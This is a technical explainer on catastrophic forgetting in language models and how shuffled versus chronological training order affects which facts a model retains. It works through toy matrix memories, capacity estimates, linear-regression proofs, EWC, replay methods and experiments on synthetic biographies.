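# How training order affects which facts a language model keeps

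## What it means for a model to learn and forget a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model gains most of that knowledge during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. All facts share the same weights, so a training step on a page about Peru also slightly changes what the model would answer about Portugal. The model keeps a fact it learned early only if later changes to the weights don't erase it.

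Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learning caused by training on new data alone. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989. Whether it happens in a large language model depends a good deal on how the training data is arranged. In ordinary pre-training, developers usually mix documents at random and a well-known fact recurs thousands of times, so the model rarely trains on new data alone.

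### One fact, one training step

The sentence "Ana Brel was born in Lyon", about an invented person, will serve as an example. Before training starts, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. The training software packs the tokens into sequences and groups many sequences into a batch, which the model processes in one training step. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used batches of 2,048 sequences in some runs and 128 in others. In the larger batch, the model would process the sentence about Ana Brel alongside about two thousand unrelated sequences.

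At every position the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "Ana Brel was born in", some of the probability goes to Lyon, some to Paris, some to "the". The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that really follows:

loss = −log p(Lyon)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5% gives a loss of 5.3, a probability of 50% gives 0.7, and a probability of 100% gives zero. The training software then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the average loss over the batch, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. After this update, the model gives "Lyon" a slightly higher probability of following the words "Ana Brel was born in".

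An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training data. To measure the effect of a single exposure, Chang and colleagues inserted passages about fictional things into the training data of partly trained versions of OLMo, a language model whose original training data is public. They measured the log probability of the right answer at every step. The log probability rose sharply after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. It peaked some steps after the exposure because the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, carries momentum from one step to the next. On this account, a model acquires a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it loses them.

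The same experiments supply a definition of retention, the share of the gain that later training leaves in place. Take the log probability of the answer before the first exposure, at the peak after the last exposure, and again some number of steps later:

retention = (log p later − log p before) / (log p at peak − log p before)

A value of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it is back where it started.

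### Order, repetition and the size of the steps

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. A fact can have many exposures in one epoch, since many documents may state it, and each further epoch repeats all of those exposures.

In shuffled order, the developer mixes the documents at random, so every part of training resembles every other. In chronological order, the model trains on the oldest documents first and the newest last. The difference matters most for facts that people write about for only a short time. Suppose a run of 10,000 steps includes ten documents that mention Ana Brel's birthplace, all from the same year. In shuffled order, the last of the ten appears, on average, about 900 steps before training ends. If chronological order puts all ten in the first 500 steps, the model has to retain the fact through the remaining 9,500 steps without seeing it again.

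The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate teaches a new fact in fewer steps but disturbs the old ones more. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, measured this tradeoff in small models that they trained first on English and then on Spanish. With a lower rate in the Spanish stage, the models kept more of their English, though the benefit shrank as the rate fell further. But at low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss on Spanish.

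Most runs lower the learning rate towards the end of a training stage, which is called annealing or cooldown. The experiments in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), for instance, start from a rate of 0.0005 and lower it along a cosine curve. A fact that appears near the end therefore changes the weights less than it would have earlier, but little training follows that could undo its effect.

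Developers often use continued pre-training, in which they train a finished model further on new text, such as recent news or medical notes, with the same next-token objective. They usually raise the learning rate again, and the training data leaves out the old documents unless someone mixes them back in. Of the common ways to train a language model, continued pre-training comes closest to the conditions under which researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting.

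### Three tests that can disagree

Researchers use three main measures of whether a model still has a fact. They can calculate the likelihood of a text, which is the probability the model gives to the right words, check which of several answers the model rates highest, or ask an open question and let the model produce its own answer. Recall strictly means answering a question correctly without the fact in the prompt, and the open question is the hardest test of it.

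A made-up example shows how much the results can differ. The table gives the probability the model assigns to each of four cities after the words "Ana Brel was born in". Between the measurements in the last two columns, the model trained for 1,000 steps on other text, much of it about people from Paris.

| City | Before the first exposure | At the peak | 1,000 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 0.5% | 50% | 20% |
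| Paris | 3% | 5% | 30% |
| Turin | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Ghent | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |

The model scores well on likelihood, since Lyon is still forty times as probable as it was at the start and the retention formula gives 80%. It also passes a multiple-choice test with Lyon, Turin and Ghent as the options, but it would fail if Paris were included. When the model is asked an open question about where Ana Brel was born, its most probable answer is Paris. Two laboratories could therefore test the same weights and reach different conclusions, one reporting that the model kept 80% of what it had learned and the other that it had forgotten the fact.

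The wording of the test matters too. Chang and colleagues tested each fictional fact with a sentence copied from the passage, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a statement that combined several sentences. An exposure raised the probability of the answer most in the copied sentence and least in the combined one. A fact may also remain in the weights in a form that the question fails to bring out, which is called spurious forgetting, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is lost.

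### Replaced facts and damaged facts

Ana Brel's employer may change, unlike her birthplace. If documents from 2015 list her employer as a bank and documents from 2021 list it as a shipping company, her job at the bank is a superseded fact, meaning one that later text contradicts. Users want the model to stop answering "the bank" when asked where she works.

Interference occurs when training on one fact damages what the model has learned about another. Suppose the model trains on the sentence "Marc Oddo was born in Porto". The sentence doesn't mention Ana Brel, but the update raises the probability of "Porto" after the words "was born in", and some of that increase can carry over to the model's prediction of her birthplace. This happens because the two facts share weights, and the amount of damage depends on how much their updates overlap.

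Marek and colleagues treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data. This suits their purpose, but it also counts a correct update of Ana Brel's employer as forgetting. Chronological training makes updates harder to distinguish from other forgetting, because the later text includes both contradictions of earlier facts and unrelated material. If a model's accuracy on the facts of 2015 has dropped by the time it trains on text from 2021, the drop alone isn't enough to determine whether contradictions or unrelated text caused it.

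Dated questions help distinguish forgetting a fact from updating it. *Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tests models on both dated and undated questions. The right answer to an undated question about someone's employer is the latest one. The right answer to a question about their employer in 2015 stays the same, so a model that starts getting it wrong after further training has forgotten something true. The study also distinguishes an "overwrite", which is later training that corrects the record of a person the model was already trained on, from an "injection", which adds a new person.

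### Why researchers invent people

Real facts make poor test material because nobody knows exactly how often a web-scale corpus mentions, for example, the capital of Peru, or in how many wordings. A model may also guess a real person's birthplace from their name. Many of the controlled experiments therefore use synthetic biographies, which describe invented people with invented attributes. This design goes back to work by Allen-Zhu and Li in 2023.

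Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues describe how to generate synthetic biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025). A program creates a population of people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of residence. For each biography, it picks a sentence template for each attribute, fills in the person's details and puts the six sentences in random order. A model cannot infer any attribute from the others. The program also holds back some templates for each person for testing. A model that correctly completes "Ana Brel is a native of" without having seen that wording about her in training has learned more than the wording of its training text.

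The method also gives a baseline. If a model has learned how common each city is, but nothing about any individual, it cannot get its loss below the entropy of the city distribution. For 200 equally common cities, that is the natural logarithm of 200, or about 5.3. A lower loss means that the model has learned something about particular people. Zucchet and colleagues found that their models quickly reached this level, where a model can write fluent biographies without having learned anyone's birthplace. The models stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people before they began to link cities to names.

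Experimenters can separate the two kinds of loss because they decide when each person appears in training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* trains a small model on two populations of 2,000 people each until it recalls every fact perfectly, then trains it on 500 new people. The new people share universities and birthplaces with the old population but no names, so nothing in the second stage contradicts the first, and any loss must come from interference. Zhao and Zhu instead used dated records, in which each of 25,000 people (more for the larger models) appears 1,000 times between 2000 and 2024. Birthdays and birth cities stay fixed, universities change a few times, and employers change more often. They trained models on the same records in both orders. A person's birthday recurs in every year's records, so it never drops out of the training data, even in chronological order.

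Experiments with biographies of this kind are limited because the models are small (Zucchet and colleagues used one with 44 million parameters outside its embedding tables), the text is monotonous, and the facts are deliberately arbitrary. Real facts are related to one another, and there is old evidence that this protects them from being forgotten.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

That evidence belongs to a debate that began in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network and describe its design in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* It had 28 input units (12 for each of the two digits and four for the operation), 50 middle-layer units, and 24 output units for the answer. Three adjacent units represented each digit's value, and neighbouring values shared two of the three,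 so 1+3 and 2+3 produced nearly the same input.

McCloskey and Cohen's network learned addition easily when the problems were drawn at random from the whole set. They then trained it on the "ones" (1+1, 1+2, 2+1 and so on) until it made no mistakes, which took about 35 passes, and afterwards on the "twos" alone. Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after the second. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of this research, French (1999) reports that accuracy fell to 20% within five learning trials and 1% after five more, with no correct answers by the fifteenth.

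The twos addition facts don't contradict the ones, since one plus three is still four, so the network lost the ones only through interference. McCloskey and Cohen also simulated a 1959 memory experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then had to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. This resembles a superseded fact, because an old cue gets a new answer. The network lost the old pairs abruptly, as it had lost the sums, whereas the human subjects lost them gradually.

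Ratciff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, showed that this forgetting was not limited to arithmetic. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether they could recognize those items. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more training, they also did not steadily improve at distinguishing old items from new ones, and sometimes they got worse. Ratcliff tried several variants of the network, including one with memories learned in advance, but none fixed either problem.

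Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the 1989 result but disputed its scope. In their replication, the network got 16 of the ones right before training on the twos, an average of 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and 2.8 after five. When they brought the ones back along with a new set of "threes", accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes. Accuracy on the threes rose about as fast at first, so this recovery alone is weak evidence that the network had kept the ones. But over 25 passes the network learned the ones faster, so some trace of them must have remained.

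Hetherington and Seidenberg's stronger point was that the training schedule was unrealistic, since schools don't teach the ones and then drop them for good before moving on to the twos. When the researchers phased the problems in and out in overlapping stages, the network still got 91% of the ones right after 35 passes without them. They were more cautious about Ratcliff's results, because recognition experiments do present simple, unrelated items in strict sequence.

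Structure among the facts also matters. French reports that McRae and Hetherington studied domains with a lot of internal regularity and found that catastrophic interference disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample of the domain. A language model has trained on a vastly larger sample of that kind before continued pre-training begins, which is one reason not to assume that the collapse seen in 1989 applies equally to it. Catastrophic interference does still occur in newer designs. Marek and colleagues trained a two-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one task after another. With standard training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one.

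## Theory: why training on a later fact changes an earlier one

Later training can weaken a model's recall of an earlier fact for two separate reasons. The new fact may interfere with the earlier one, or the model may lack room for both. Interference can occur with only two facts and one matrix, so we can calculate the damage exactly.

### Two facts in one matrix

Suppose Ana Brel was born in Lyon and Marc Oddo in Porto. A vector k₁, the key, represents Ana, and a vector v₁, the value, represents Lyon. Marc's key is k₂, and Porto's value is v₂. A matrix W stores Ana's birthplace if W k₁ = v₁. The answer for any key k is the city whose vector has the largest dot product with W k.

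All four vectors have length 1. The two values are at right angles, so the cities are easy to tell apart. The keys may point partly in the same direction, and their dot product c measures this overlap. It is 0 for unrelated keys and 1 for identical ones.

If W starts at zero and we train it on Ana's birthplace until the answer is exact, we get W₁ = v₁k₁ᵀ. This matrix maps k₁ to v₁, and maps any other key to v₁ scaled by that key's overlap with k₁. Marc's key has overlap c with k₁, so W₁ already maps it to c v₁, a weak "Lyon" signal.

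Now train on Marc's birthplace alone. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error adds a small multiple of (v₂ − W k₂)k₂ᵀ, which is the current error times the key. When the error reaches zero, the matrix is

W₂ = W₁ + (v₂ − c v₁)k₂ᵀ

and the output for Ana has become

W₂k₁ = v₁ + c(v₂ − c v₁) = (1 − c²)v₁ + c v₂

With an overlap of 0.1, the output is 0.99 of Lyon and 0.10 of Porto, so the memory still returns Lyon as Ana's birthplace. With an overlap of 0.7, the output is 0.51 of Lyon and 0.70 of Porto, so the memory returns Porto, although no training example gave that as her birthplace. The answer changes from Lyon to Porto at an overlap c of about 0.62, where 1 − c² equals c. An overlap of 1 means that the same key gets a new value, as with a superseded fact, and the old answer disappears completely.

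If Marc comes first and Ana second, the same algebra gives (1 − c²)v₂ + c v₁ for Marc and the exact answer for Ana. In either order, training on the second fact distorts the answer to the first. For any overlap below 1, some matrix answers both questions exactly, so the distortion doesn't come from a lack of capacity.

### Why the order matters

Order would make no difference if training added the two facts together, because the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ is the same in either order. The sum gives v₁ + c v₂ for Ana and v₂ + c v₁ for Marc, so both answers are still right with an overlap of c = 0.7.

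Each step of gradient descent instead corrects the error at the current weights. When Marc's fact is trained second, the matrix's output for his key already contains a trace of Lyon, which would not be there if his fact were trained first. The correction removes this trace through the term −c v₁ in the formula for W₂, and that term also reduces the Lyon component of Ana's answer by c².

Plain addition has its own drawback, because it adds a sentence again each time the sentence appears. If Marc's sentence appears twice and Ana's once, with an overlap of 0.7, the sum for Ana is v₁ + 1.4v₂, and her answer still changes to Porto. An error-correcting rule makes no further change once an answer is exact.

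Returning to the old fact repairs the damage. Training on Ana again leaves an error on Marc that is c times the error just corrected, and training on Marc again passes c times that error back to Ana. Each full cycle therefore shrinks Ana's error by a factor of c². With an overlap of 0.7 the error roughly halves each time:

| Output for Ana after training on Marc | Lyon | Porto |
|---|---|---|
| First time | 0.51 | 0.70 |
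| Second time, with Ana repeated in between | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Third time | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Fourth time | 0.94 | 0.08 |

With an overlap of 0.95, each cycle removes only a tenth of the error.

The effect on the earlier fact also depends on how much training the later one gets. If training stops after correcting a share s of Marc's error, the output for Ana is (1 − s c²)v₁ + s c v₂. With an overlap of 0.7, Marc's answer becomes right once s passes 41%, and Ana's stays right until s reaches 84%. Between those points both answers are right, though neither output is exact. A small learning rate or a short run can therefore preserve the old fact, but only because it leaves the new one partly learned.

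### Overlap in a real model

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) explains the sense in which a transformer's many matrices work like W. Gradient descent builds a weight matrix as a weighted sum of products of input and output vectors, with one product for each association. The sum works as a memory as long as those vectors are nearly at right angles, as random vectors in high dimensions are. In 768 dimensions, the typical overlap between two random vectors is about 0.04.

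Small overlaps can still add up, and they do far more harm when the new facts all have the same answer. Suppose the memory then learns the birthplaces of ten more people, whose keys each overlap Ana's by 0.1 and don't overlap one another. If they come from ten different cities, the output for Ana is 0.9 of Lyon and 0.1 of each other city, so the memory still answers Lyon. If all ten come from Porto, the output is 0.9 of Lyon and 1.0 of Porto, so the answer changes to Porto.

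Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the role of overlap in pre-trained language models. They taught the models invented facts by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with answers. Some invented subjects had realistic names, such as the city "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After a model learned that Bergadena was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts when the subjects had realistic names, but it stayed near zero when they had random identifiers, even after a million new facts.

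This is good evidence for interference rather than limited capacity, since a million new facts should take up the same capacity whatever their subjects are called. But the evidence comes from fine-tuning on short questions, whereas continued pre-training on ordinary prose mixes many degrees of overlap.

### When the memory is full

A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information, even with an ideal training method. Marek and colleagues put the capacity of modern transformers at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the same range. The low and high ends of the range come from different kinds of test.

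Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on synthetic biographies. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models filled to capacity stored about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, models stored about 1 bit per parameter, so how much of a model's capacity is used for facts depends on how often the facts recur in training.

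The higher figure comes from random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on larger and larger sets of these strings until the total amount memorized stopped rising. It levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 bits with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added very little.

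To turn bits into people, count the possible biographies. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, a person has one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers, and one of two pronouns. The base-2 logarithm of the product is 47.6, so it takes 47.6 bits to specify one person's attributes. For a model with 6 million parameters:

- at 2 bits per parameter, 12,000,000 / 47.6 ≈ 252,000 people
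- at 4 bits per parameter, 24,000,000 / 47.6 ≈ 504,000 people

The lower estimate is the better guide because it is based on facts in sentences. If the model must also be able to produce the names, each person takes nearly 10 more bits, and the lower estimate drops to about 210,000 people. The invented people in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) are simpler to describe and need only 33.39 bits each, so the same model could hold between 359,000 and 719,000 of them.

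None of these constants is universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test with random labels to another family of small transformers and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would leave room for fewer than 100,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's people. Ordinary text also takes up space. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures to each useful fact, but the reduction was only a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures.

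Suppose the 6-million-parameter model is full and then trains on 10,000 new people, whose attributes amount to 476,000 bits. Morris and colleagues prove that the information a model holds about its separate training examples cannot total more than the information in its weights, so to store the new attributes, the model must lose at least 476,000 bits about something else. The proof doesn't show which information is lost. The model might lose 10,000 old people entirely, or become a little less certain about everyone. It can also replace details with general patterns, as Morris and colleagues saw on real text once the training set exceeded the model's capacity.

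A capacity limit applies in shuffled order too, where all facts compete for space throughout training, but the order determines which facts are lost. If facts about the earlier people never reappear, nothing in the training signal preserves them, and facts about the new people replace them. Marek and colleagues found such a tradeoff in a model of this size that they had trained on 100 billion tokens.

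For the matrix memory there is an exact limit. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derive that a large matrix with d rows and d columns can hold p facts with random keys and p different answers, up to the point where

p ln p = d²/2

The matrix has d² entries, and picking one of p answers takes log₂ p bits, so this comes to about 0.72 bits per entry. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, the formula gives roughly 29,000 facts. Matrices trained by gradient descent stored many more facts than the plain sum described above. The plain sum scores some correct answers much higher than necessary and others too low, while the best matrix scores each correct answer just above its strongest competitor. Correcting errors therefore lets a matrix store more facts, but it also makes the result depend on the order of the facts when they arrive one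 after another.

### Proofs about order in linear regression

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved how much a model can forget when it trains on a series of tasks in sequence. Their model predicts a number by taking the dot product of an input with a weight vector w, so it is equivalent to one row of the matrix W. A task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs. The model trains on one task until it fits perfectly, then moves to the next with no access to earlier data.

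They assume that there are more weights than any one task can determine, and that a single vector w* of length at most 1 fits all the tasks. The later tasks therefore never contradict the earlier ones. Under these assumptions, training moves w to the nearest point that fits the current task:

new w = old w + X⁺(y − X · old w)

Here X holds the task's inputs, y holds the correct outputs, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which converts an error in the outputs into the smallest weight change that removes it. As in the matrix memory, the correction depends on the error at the current weights. Each correction moves w closer to w* or leaves it at the same distance. The error on an earlier task can still rise, because the remaining difference between w and w*, even if smaller, may affect that task's outputs more.

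Evron and colleagues define forgetting as the average squared error over all tasks seen so far, which cannot exceed 1 in their setting. Their results depend heavily on task order.

If the model sees each task only once, some task sequences bring forgetting arbitrarily close to 1 as the number of tasks grows. In one such sequence, each task closely resembles the one before it, so each correction brings w only slightly closer to w*. Most of the tasks come near the start of the sequence and are almost at right angles to the last one. Gradual changes between tasks can therefore cause as much forgetting as a sudden change.

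If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle, forgetting must fall towards zero. After k rounds, each training on one of T tasks, forgetting is at most T²/√k. If each round's task is instead chosen at random, expected forgetting is at most 9d/k, where d is the number of weights, regardless of the number of tasks. In a demonstration with 128 tasks designed to make the cycle perform badly, random order led to less forgetting than the cycle.

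Shuffled pre-training resembles the random order, and a chronological run whose old subjects never return resembles the single pass. The comparison supports shuffling, but these are worst-case bounds, not estimates for a particular model. The bound for random order is also very loose when there are many weights. With a million weights, it drops below the maximum of 1 only after nine million rounds.

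For two alternating tasks, Evron and colleagues find the same rate of recovery as in the matrix memory. Each cycle multiplies the largest possible distance to w* by the squared cosine of the angle between the tasks, which is c² for unit keys with overlap c. Their result for a single pass through two tasks looks different at first. They find no forgetting at angles of 0 or 90 degrees and the most at angles in between, whereas in the matrix memory the damage keeps growing as the keys become more alike.

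The limit on the length of w* explains the difference. It forces similar inputs to have similar answers, so nearly identical tasks can conflict only slightly. This limit doesn't hold for facts about people. Two people with almost the same name can come from unrelated cities, and the weights needed to tell them apart grow without bound as their keys become more similar. Arbitrary facts are therefore harder to protect than the smooth relationships regression usually deals with.

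### Facts as word frequencies

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of continued pre-training for a one-layer transformer. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Ana Brel, birthplace, Lyon. The subject and relation each span several tokens, and the object is a single token that follows a fixed cue such as "was". The model has one attention head and learns by plain gradient descent. The derivation assumes the attention weights change much more slowly than the weights that store associations.

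In this model, every token in the sentence votes on the answer. The score of an object o is the sum over tokens s of z(s) · y(o, s), where y(o, s) measures how strongly the token supports that object and z(s) is the attention the token receives. Wang and colleagues show that training pulls each token's contribution towards

ln Pr(s | o) + (1/L) ln Pr(o)

where L is the number of tokens. Pr(s | o) is the probability of finding the token in a sentence whose answer is o, and Pr(o) is how common the answer is. Added up over all tokens, this is the formula of a naive Bayes classifier, a standard method that treats each word as an independent piece of evidence.

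The one-layer model therefore stores Ana Brel's birthplace across the entries for "Ana" and "Brel", which also reflect everyone else with either name. Training changes a token's entries only when that token appears, so learning about a new person called Ana Costa would change what "Ana" contributes but not what "Brel" contributes. This agrees with what Kaplan and colleagues found when comparing name-like subjects with random identifiers.

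According to a second theorem, tokens that narrow down the answer should receive more attention, and tokens that occur with every answer should receive less. In the one-layer model, the correlation between the attention a token received and the diversity of its answers was below −0.8, as predicted. The same idea helps explain why varied wording matters. When a model trains on only one biography per person, a particular phrase can identify the answer as well as the name does, so the model learns to rely on the phrase. Pythia-160M (160 million parameters) got the first token of the answer right for 95% of facts in unfamiliar biographies after training on five biographies per person, and for 15% after training on one.

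Wang and colleagues study continued training by tracking the distance between a token's current entries and their target. This distance has two parts. The first is what remains of the starting distance, which shrinks with every update. The second is a fluctuation caused by individual examples, which never fully disappears and which they think helps the model keep rare facts. Pre-training affects only the first part, so if training on new text goes on long enough, the entries end up reflecting only the frequencies in the new text, and the model loses the old facts.

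In their experiment, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B were trained on biographies of 100,000 people and then on biographies of 20,000 new people. None of the original people appeared in the second stage, and the theory predicts the most forgetting under this condition. First-token accuracy on the old facts fell from 95% to 9% in Pythia and from 95% to 25% in Qwen. These losses are severe, but smaller than the total loss the theory predicts if training continues indefinitely.

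### Why a penalty on weight changes does little

One common defence against forgetting is regularization, which adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, estimates how important each weight was for the old data and penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. Wang and colleagues conclude that such penalties slow forgetting but don't change how much the model eventually forgets.

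They argue that the penalty can preserve a token's contribution only if every one of its entries counts as important. Training on the new text freely changes the unimportant entries, which is enough to change the answer because the answer depends on how all the objects score against one another. They consider it unrealistic for every entry to be important in a model that stores many facts.

The matrix memory suggests a more cautious version of this conclusion. Adding a uniform penalty of strength λ to the training on Marc's birthplace does move the endpoint, because training then corrects only a share 1/(1 + λ) of the error in his answer. But stopping early with s = 1/(1 + λ) has exactly the same effect. The penalty preserves part of Ana's answer by giving up the same share of the correction to Marc's. EWC can do better only if the two facts depend on different weights. If every component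 of Ana's key has the same size, EWC treats all the weights as equally important and becomes the uniform penalty.

The experiments fit this reading. Wang and colleagues compared models at a similar level of success on the new facts, stopping training once first-token accuracy on the new people passed 90%. At that point Pythia got about 9% of the old facts right, both without a penalty and with each of three strengths of EWC. Qwen kept 25% without a penalty and between 13% and 23% with one. The penalties also made complete answers harder to learn. Pythia gave 69% of the new answers in full without EWC and between 10% and 40% with it.

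Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and fell to 78% during ordinary fine-tuning on new facts. With EWC and several other methods that restrict the weights, accuracy ended between 78% and 84%.

### Replay and the STOC method

Replay changes the frequencies the model is trained to match. If a share α of the training text is new and the rest is old, each token's target is a mix of its new and old frequencies in the same proportions. The old facts then affect where training ends as well as where it starts, much as training on Ana's birthplace again repaired it in the matrix memory.

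Developers often lack the original training data, so Wang and colleagues designed STOC ("Selecting Tokens via attentiOn Contribution"), which has the model write its own replay text. STOC takes a passage from the new data, measures the average attention each token receives across all layers and heads, and cuts out short snippets where attention is high. The old model then continues each snippet, and STOC removes duplicates and uses the remaining continuations as replay data. They reason that high attention marks tokens with specific associations, so these snippets should prompt the model to produce old facts that share tokens with the new ones.

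The main comparison is with LAMOL, an earlier method that prompts the model with a special token instead of a snippet. The table shows first-token accuracy on the old biographies when two-thirds of the training text was new, and includes the result for training without replay.

| Replay text | Pythia-160M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 25% |
| LAMOL | 21% | 67% |
| STOC | 55% | 69% |

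Accuracy on the new facts was about the same for both methods. In Pythia, snippets chosen at random reached only 18%, so selecting them by attention helped. But STOC beat LAMOL by a large margin only in the smaller model, and even there only 30% of the old answers were complete, down from 81% before the new training. When Wang and colleagues replayed real old biographies to Qwen, one for each person, accuracy stayed at 95%. When they used two biographies for half the people and none for the others, accuracy was 83%, so it helps to cover as many facts as possible.

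They also trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on a billion tokens that included legal text. Without replay, the models scored 22% and 24% on the non-legal subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. LAMOL raised both scores to about 39%, and STOC raised them to 40% and 42%. On three collections of real facts, STOC usually scored a few points higher than training without replay, but its lead over LAMOL was small, and in one case it had none. On realistic data, most of the benefit comes from using replay at all, and the theory's advice on choosing prompts adds a little.

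### Where the assumptions fail

The matrix memory and the regression model both have fixed inputs. In a transformer, earlier layers compute the key that a later layer receives, and training changes those earlier layers too, so two subjects whose keys hardly overlap at the start of continued pre-training may overlap more by the end. Kaplan and colleagues observed this kind of drift in the internal representations of subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data. The linear proofs carry over to deep networks only when the network is so wide that its weights barely move.

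The proofs also assume that the model trains on one task until it fits that task exactly. Ordinary pre-training takes one step on each mixed batch, so it corrects only a small share of each error before the model trains on other text. Real text also contains contradictions, so no single set of weights can fit all of it.

The one-layer theory has a more basic limit, as an invented example shows. Suppose Ana Brel and Marc Costa were born in Lyon, and Ana Costa and Marc Brel in Porto. Each first name and each surname appears once with each city. If each token can only add a fixed amount to each city's score, no choice of amounts gets all four people right. A real transformer can combine the parts of a name in its early layers and treat the full name as one subject. Wang and colleagues say combining tokens this way is the hardest thing for their theory to explain. It matters for forgetting because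 a model that stores "Ana Brel" as a unit should be less likely to confuse her with other Anas.

The derivation also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments use the AdamW optimizer. AdamW rescales the update for each weight and shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so even the entries of a token that never appears will change. The experiments with Pythia and Qwen show that the main predictions can hold without these assumptions, but they don't show that the theory correctly explains why.

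Finally, none of these models include the normalization layers that transformers use to rescale their internal signals. Normalization can change the form that forgetting takes. The associative memory in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reproduces spurious forgetting when it has a normalization layer, the keys are similar, and the new answers are drawn from a narrow range.

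## Experiments that train the same facts in two orders

The linear regression proofs favour shuffled order, but they describe worst cases for simple models. To measure the effect of order in a language model, researchers can train two models on the same records, one in chronological order and the other shuffled, and ask both the same questions. Zhao and Zhu did this in October 2026 with their dated records of invented people.

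Each record states six attributes of one person in one year. A person has about 40 records for each year. People typically change university and field of study three times and employer ten times. The smallest model, with 110 million parameters, trained on records of 24,000 of the 25,000 people, and the researchers held out the other 1,000 to add later. The larger models have 350 million and 682 million parameters.

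One epoch of the smallest run has 24 million records and takes about 9,400 steps, so in chronological order the model trains on each year for about 375 steps. The main runs lasted five epochs, so the ordered models went from 2000 to 2024 five times.

### Recall by year during training

Every 125 steps, Zhao and Zhu asked the model about the years 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, using 200 people for each attribute that changes over time. The prompt gave the year, the name and the attribute and stopped just before the answer. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to all the possible values, such as all the employers in the data. An answer counted as right if the person held that value at any time during that year.

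The shuffled model did well on all four years, even within the first epoch. It also did well on batches it had not yet trained on. Each batch is a random sample of records from the same careers, so a new record mostly repeats information from earlier ones.

The ordered model did well on a year only around the time it trained on that year. In every epoch, accuracy for 2005 rose as the model trained on the 2005 records, then fell as training moved on. The model trained on other years for about 9,000 steps before it returned to the 2005 records. Zhao and Zhu show these accuracies only as shades on a heatmap, so the exact size of each drop is unclear.

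The questions cover only facts that change, so accuracy may drop because the ordered model gives the latest answer whatever year the question mentions, rather than because unrelated training wiped out the old answer. By a rough calculation, if the changes fall at random points between 2000 and 2024, someone who changes employer ten times has only a 17% chance of still having their 2020 employer at the end of 2024, so such a model would usually get their 2020 employer wrong. The table gives the share of questions that a model would get right at the end of an epoch if it always gave the latest value.

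| Year in the question | University (three changes) | Employer (ten changes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1% | 0% |
| 2010 | 9% | 0% |
| 2015 | 26% | 1% |
| 2020 | 59% | 17% |

A model could therefore lose nearly all its accuracy on 2005 by ignoring the date. This could happen without interference from other people's records, because newer facts about the same person would have replaced older ones.

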